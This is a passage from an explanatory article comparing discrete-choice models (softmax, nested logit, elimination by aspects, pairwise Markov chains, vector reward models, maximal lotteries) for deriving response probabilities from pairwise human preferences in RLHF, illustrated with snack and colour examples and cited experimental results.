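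Reproducing the shares also assumes that each vote expresses a preference worth keeping. *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes genuine preferences from answers by people who have no real view, preferences that people form only when asked, and artefacts of how researchers ask. If 20% of annotators choose a wrong answer by mistake, a system that reproduces the shares will give that answer 20% of the time, which benefits nobody.

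Slocum and colleagues make a similar point about their own method. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in the data they used, and much of this disagreement may be noise. A low temperature removes such noise, roughly as a majority vote would. Their models performed best with settings between the usual sharp distribution and full proportionality.

For questions with a right answer, the best response is the better target, and variety is useful mainly for finding it. For matters of taste, the shares deserve more weight, but drawing one answer at random is a poor way to respect them, because many people get an answer meant for someone else. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* studies systems that return several responses and let the user choose. In the group where half the people wanted a brief answer and half a detailed one, offering both would give everyone their first choice. But we can't tell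 from that group's pairwise rates which two answers to offer, since every pair splits evenly.

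## Other ways to get probabilities over many responses

Economists and psychologists have developed several models that relax the choice axiom. Most describe choices from a fixed list of options, such as ways of getting to work. We can compare them on the snack experiment, where KitKat beat M&M's 83.9% of the time, M&M's beat Fruit Snacks 58.1%, and KitKat beat Fruit Snacks 61.3%. The softmax fitted to these rates gave KitKat 57% of first choices, Fruit Snacks 23% and M&M's 21%.

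### Several types of people

A mixture of softmaxes assumes that the population contains several types of people, each with their own scores. If type $t$ makes up a share $w_t$ of the population and gives response $i$ the score $r_{it}$, then

$$P_S(i)=\sum_t w_t\,\frac{e^{r_{it}}}{\sum_{j\in S}e^{r_{jt}}}.$$

The mixture can violate IIA even though each type satisfies it. In the pet example, dog lovers give both cat words very low scores, so "dog" keeps its 50% when "feline" is added. This only partly solves the problem, because someone who wavers between dogs and cats still chooses by a softmax, and an extra cat word makes them more likely to choose cats.

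*Pairwise Choice Markov Chains* (Ragain and Ugander, 2016) cites a theorem by Daniel McFadden and Kenneth Train that mixtures of softmaxes can approximate any population of rankings as closely as we like. A mixture can therefore match the snack rates and produce majority cycles. It always satisfies regularity, because each softmax in it does.

This flexibility is also the main difficulty, because many mixtures of tastes fit the pairwise rates, including the one Si gives for the snacks. We need people's choices from sets of three or more to decide between these mixtures.

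### Groups and shared features

Nested logit puts similar options into groups. A person first picks a group and then picks an option within it. For a group $G$, the chance of picking the group is proportional to

$$W_G=\Big(\sum_{i\in G}e^{r_i/\lambda}\Big)^{\lambda},$$

where the sum covers the group's available options, and the choice within the group is a softmax of $r_i/\lambda$. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how different the options in the group are. If every $\lambda$ is 1, the model is the ordinary softmax. As $\lambda$ approaches 0, exact duplicates count as one option. In the pet example, with "cat" and "feline" in one group and all scores equal, "dog" gets a share of $1/(1+2^\lambda)$, which is 33% at $\lambda=1$, 41% at 0.5 and almost 50% near 0.

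Two options from different groups have the usual Bradley-Terry odds. Within a group, the log-odds are the score difference divided by $\lambda$. The option with the higher score wins the majority in both cases, so nested logit can't produce a cycle.

For the snacks, we can put KitKat and M&M's in a chocolate group. The log-odds of beating Fruit Snacks are 0.46 for KitKat and 0.33 for M&M's, so KitKat's score must be 0.13 higher than M&M's. KitKat's log-odds of beating M&M's are 1.65, which requires $\lambda$ to be 0.13/1.65, or about 0.08. The model then reproduces all three pairwise rates and gives KitKat 52% of first choices, Fruit Snacks 38% and M&M's 10%. The model has three adjustable numbers to fit three rates, so the perfect fit is no evidence for it. But neither of the other two groupings would fit with a $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, the range that guarantees regularity.

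Amos Tversky's elimination by aspects (1972) starts from features instead of groups. Each option has a set of features, called aspects, and each aspect has a weight. *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions* (2020) describes the procedure:

1. Pick an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, from those that some but not all of the remaining options have.
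2. Discard every option without that aspect.
3. Repeat until one option remains. If the remaining options all have the same aspects, pick one of them at random.

Suppose the aspect "chocolate" has weight 1.337, and each snack also has an aspect of its own, with weight 0.246 for KitKat, 0.047 for M&M's and 1 for Fruit Snacks. These weights reproduce the three pairwise rates. When all three snacks are available, a person picks "chocolate" first 51% of the time, which eliminates Fruit Snacks, and then chooses KitKat over M&M's 84% of the time. Including the cases where the person first picks an aspect that only one snack has, the shares are 52% for KitKat, 38% for Fruit Snacks and 10% for M&M's. Nested logit gives the same shares to the nearest percentage point. According to *When is Assortment Optimization Optimal?* (2021), nested logit approaches elimination by aspects as $\lambda$ goes to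 0.

Elimination by aspects also handles duplicates and satisfies regularity. It can't produce cycles, because aspects that two options share don't affect the choice between them, so the option whose aspects have the larger total weight is always chosen more than half the time.

Both models need information that pairwise votes don't contain. *Learning Structure in Nested Logit Models* (2020) notes that someone must specify the groups, and that many studies report results for several groupings. A developer could group chatbot responses by their embeddings, but would then face the problem of choosing a distance, just as when reweighting near-duplicates.

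Nested logit often predicts unseen choices better than the softmax. In *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* (2026), it had the higher likelihood in 154 of 160 tests and improved the log-likelihood by 8.2% on average. The tests repeatedly resampled the same datasets, so they aren't independent. On the training choices, the gain ranged from 0.4% on one dataset to more than 21% on another. In a smaller test on where people go fishing, *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2022) reports prediction errors of 0.050 and 0.058 for two nested logits and 0.048 and 0.058 for two versions of the softmax, so nested logit showed no clear benefit there.

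### Fitting rankings to observed choices

Another approach is to fit a population of rankings without assuming types or groups. Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues (2023), in *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates*, start from the observed first-choice shares in sets of a fixed size $k$ and look for the population whose predicted shares have the smallest average error.

This is a linear program whose unknowns are the shares of people who have each possible ranking. Ten options already have 3.6 million rankings, so the practical method starts with just one. It repeatedly finds the best mixture of the rankings it has so far, then searches for another ranking that would reduce the error, until the search finds none.

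With $k=2$, the method can reproduce any pairwise rates that some population of rankings could produce, including cycles in which each response beats the next 58% of the time. It handles duplicates if people rank them next to each other, and regularity always holds. But it returns only one of the populations that fit the pairwise rates.

Larger sets narrow the possibilities, but the method then needs data on nearly all sets of size $k$. Suppose everyone ranks four particular responses below all the others. One of those four can win a set of four only when the set is exactly those four. A researcher who skips that set therefore can't learn its winner from other sets of four. There are 1,820 sets of four among 16 responses, and 635,376 among 64.

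The method fits observed choices very closely. For ten kinds of sushi, the errors in a set's five shares added up to 0.0002 on average, compared with 0.08 for the softmax. Its advantage is smaller on held-out choices. Across seven datasets and four set sizes, the population of rankings had the lower error in 17 of 28 comparisons and the softmax in 11, including all four comparisons on shopping trips. Chierichetti and colleagues derived the sushi and election choices from people's rankings, which favours a model made of rankings.

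### Switching between options

A pairwise choice Markov chain turns any table of pairwise rates into shares for larger sets. It models a person who holds one option and keeps considering whether to exchange it for another. While holding $i$, they switch to $j$ at rate $p(j,i)$, so better options attract more switches. An option's predicted share is the long-run fraction of time the person holds it.

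Let $K$, $F$ and $M$ be the long-run shares of KitKat, Fruit Snacks and M&M's. For these shares to stay constant, departures from each snack must equal arrivals:

$$\begin{aligned}
(0.387+0.161)\,K &= 0.613\,F+0.839\,M\\
(0.613+0.581)\,F &= 0.387\,K+0.419\,M\\
(0.839+0.419)\,M &= 0.161\,K+0.581\,F
\end{aligned}$$

The last equation gives $M=0.128K+0.462F$. Substituting this into the first gives $F=0.441K$, so $M=0.332K$. Since the shares add up to 1, $K$ is 1/1.773. The shares are therefore 56% for KitKat, 25% for Fruit Snacks and 19% for M&M's.

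With only two options, the person holds $i$ for a fraction $p(i,j)$ of the time, so the chain reproduces every pairwise rate, even in a cycle. If the rates fit Bradley-Terry, the chain gives the softmax. To check this, set each option's share proportional to $e^{r_i}$. The flow from $i$ to $j$ is then proportional to

$$e^{r_i}\times\frac{e^{r_j}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}},$$

which is the same in both directions, so the shares stay constant.

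The chain can violate regularity, as it does here. M&M's get 16% of choices against KitKat alone but 19% when Fruit Snacks are also available. Ragain and Ugander see this flexibility as an advantage because the attraction effect, among others, also violates regularity. In the snack example, though, the violation comes from the formula, since nobody observed choices among all three snacks.

Duplicates remain a problem. Ragain and Ugander prove that copying every option the same number of times doesn't change any option's total share across its copies, but copying only one option still shifts the shares. In Debreu's example, the listener with two Beethoven recordings and one Debussy switches from the Debussy to either Beethoven at a total rate of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, and back at a rate of 0.6. The Debussy's share is therefore 0.6/1.4, or 43%, the same softmax answer that Debreu objected to. In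 the chain, though, this share doesn't depend on which conductor the listener prefers.

The calculation also assumes that the two switching rates for each pair add up to 1. In the general model they can have any positive total, and the pairwise rate fixes only their ratio. If people switched between the two chocolate snacks much faster than between the other pairs, the shares would be 63%, 25% and 12%, with the same pairwise rates. Fitting the general model therefore requires choices from larger sets as well as pairwise choices.

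Ragain and Ugander fitted the general model to 5,029 commutes and 3,157 shopping trips in the San Francisco area. On held-out commutes, its error was 36% lower than the softmax's and 24% lower than that of a mixture of softmaxes. For shopping trips, the main text reports reductions of 47% and 32%, but the supplement reports 31% and 19%. They fitted the switching rates to choices among all the options each traveller had, so the results show that the chain can describe choices from sets, but don't show that it can predict those choices from pairwise votes.

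### Modelling pairs without a score

A reward model can also give each response several numbers instead of one. In *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a language model assigns response $i$ a vector $v_i$. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of $i$ beating $j$ are

$$v_{i1}v_{j2}-v_{i2}v_{j1}.$$

Swapping $i$ and $j$ reverses the sign, as it should. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to $v_{i1}-v_{j1}$, which is Bradley-Terry. Otherwise it can represent patterns that a single score per response cannot. For example, the vectors (1, 0) for KitKat, (0, 1.649) for M&M's and (−0.197, 0.460) for Fruit Snacks reproduce all three snack rates. With longer vectors, the log-odds are a sum of such terms, and the model can reproduce any table of pairwise rates.

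A model that processes two responses together could do the same, but it would need a separate calculation for every pair, while the vector model processes each response only once. The pairwise model's output could also depend on the order of the responses.

On cycles built artificially from a dataset of AI ratings, the vector model correctly predicted 100% of held-out comparisons, while Bradley-Terry predicted 50–63%. On RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, the vector model's best version scored 82.3% to Bradley-Terry's 74.9% when built on a language model with 2 billion parameters, but only 91.9% to 90.6% with 8 billion. The benefit for training language models is less clear. After three rounds of training with the 8-billion-parameter versions, the language model trained with the vector model had a slightly higher win rate against GPT-4 Turbo than the one trained with Bradley-Terry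 (41.6% vs. 40.9%). Its answers were also longer, and its win rate was lower after correcting for length (39.5% vs. 42.6%).

The vectors predict only pairwise rates. To get probabilities over a larger set, we still need a rule for combining the rates, such as the Markov chain or a game.

### Choosing a distribution by a game

A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities for choosing a response. If one response is drawn from it and another from any other set of probabilities, a randomly chosen person will prefer the second at most half the time. A maximal lottery can be found with a linear program, using only pairwise preference rates.

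If one response beats every other, as KitKat does, naming it is the best strategy, so the lottery gives it 100%. If three responses form a cycle, each one's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. Suppose A beats B by 20 points, B beats C by 40 and C beats A by 10. Then A gets 40/70 (57%), B gets 10/70 (14%) and C gets 20/70 (29%).

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes this distribution as the target for training language models. The paper shows that an existing training method, Nash learning from human feedback, has the same solution if people who are indifferent between two responses choose at random.

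The idea was tested by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons to name a favourite colour. In one population, 40% of people ranked red first, then green, then blue, and the other 60% ranked blue first, then red, then green. Most people preferred blue to each of the other colours, but red won the most comparisons overall.

| Population | Standard RLHF | Maximal lottery training |
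|---|---|---|
| Two colours, 60% prefer blue to red | Nearly always blue | Nearly always blue |
| The same preferences, with green added | Nearly always red | Nearly always blue |
| Three equal groups whose rankings form a cycle | One colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The results match the theory, but the test favoured the lottery. The standard method learned a reward model and had no penalty for drifting from the starting model, which helps explain why it settled on a single colour. The lottery training looked up the pairwise rates directly, and a tenth of each training batch was an even sample of the three colours. With only three possible answers, the experiment provides little evidence about text, where a single response that beats all others may not exist. For text, Maura-Rivero and colleagues suggest the weaker goal of staying within the smallest group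 of responses whose members each beat every response outside it.

They describe the lottery as independent of irrelevant alternatives, meaning that a collective choice between two options should depend only on how people rank those two. Luce uses the term in a different sense.

A maximal lottery is a decision about what to output, not a forecast of what people would choose. When the simulated population chooses among all three colours, 40% pick red, but the lottery gives red zero probability. Even with only two options, it gives all the probability to one that wins 51% of the time. The lottery can also change abruptly even when people's first choices hardly change. If KitKat's win rate against Fruit Snacks fell from 51% to 49% and the other rates stayed the same, KitKat's probability would drop from 100% to 19% and Fruit Snacks' would rise from 0% to 79%.

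That example also violates regularity, since KitKat would get 0% against Fruit Snacks alone but 19% once M&M's joined them. But duplicates do not help or harm the responses outside their group. In the pet example, every pair ties, so any distribution is a maximal lottery and the rule does not determine the probabilities.

### The methods compared

These are the probabilities that each method gives for the snacks:

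| Method | KitKat | Fruit Snacks | M&M's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 57% | 23% | 21% |
| Nested logit or elimination by aspects | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| One mixture of tastes | 61% | 39% | 0% |
| Markov chain | 56% | 25% | 19% |
| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The methods also differ in what they allow and what data they need:

| Method | Reproduces pairwise rates | Allows cycles | Handles duplicates | Regularity | Data needed |
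|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | Only if they fit Bradley-Terry | No | No | Holds | Pairs |
| Mixture of softmaxes | If a population of rankings could | Yes | If types are clear-cut | Holds | Choices from three or more |
| Nested logit | Some that break SST | No | Within a group | Holds if $\lambda\le1$ | Set choices and groups |
| Elimination by aspects | Some that break SST | No | Yes | Holds | Set choices and aspects |
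| Fitted rankings | If a population of rankings could | Yes | Yes | Holds | Most sets of size $k$ |
| Markov chain | Always | Yes | No | Can fail | Pairs, if switching rates add up to 1 |
| Vector model | Always, with long enough vectors | Yes | No prediction | No prediction | Pairs |
| Maximal lottery | No | Yes | Yes | Can fail | Pairs |

### Why keep the softmax

For the eight ways of travelling to the shops, the softmax has 8 parameters, compared with 48 for the mixture of six softmaxes and 56 for the Markov chain. With sixteen responses, the chain would have 240 switching rates. When Ragain and Ugander simulated choices from a softmax, the softmax predicted them slightly better than the chain did.

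It is also easy to fit, because with one free score per option the likelihood has a single peak, and any sensible algorithm finds the best scores. The chain's likelihood can have several peaks, and Ragain and Ugander report that their algorithm occasionally took a bad step and never recovered. Nested logit has a similar difficulty, and *Globally Optimal Estimation of Nested Logit Models* presents a search method that is guaranteed to find the best fit.

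Another advantage for reward models is that one network can score new responses. The travel models learn separate parameters for each option, so they can't assign a probability to a new option unless researchers tie those parameters to features of the options.

The softmax can get the order of the first-choice shares right even when the shares are wrong. In any population of rankings with the observed snack rates, KitKat gets 45–61% of first choices, Fruit Snacks 23–39% and M&M's 0–16%. These ranges don't overlap, so the order is always KitKat, Fruit Snacks, M&M's, even though most people prefer M&M's to Fruit Snacks. The softmax gives the same order. In other populations it gets the order wrong, as with the readers whose medium-length summary had the highest score but the fewest first choices.
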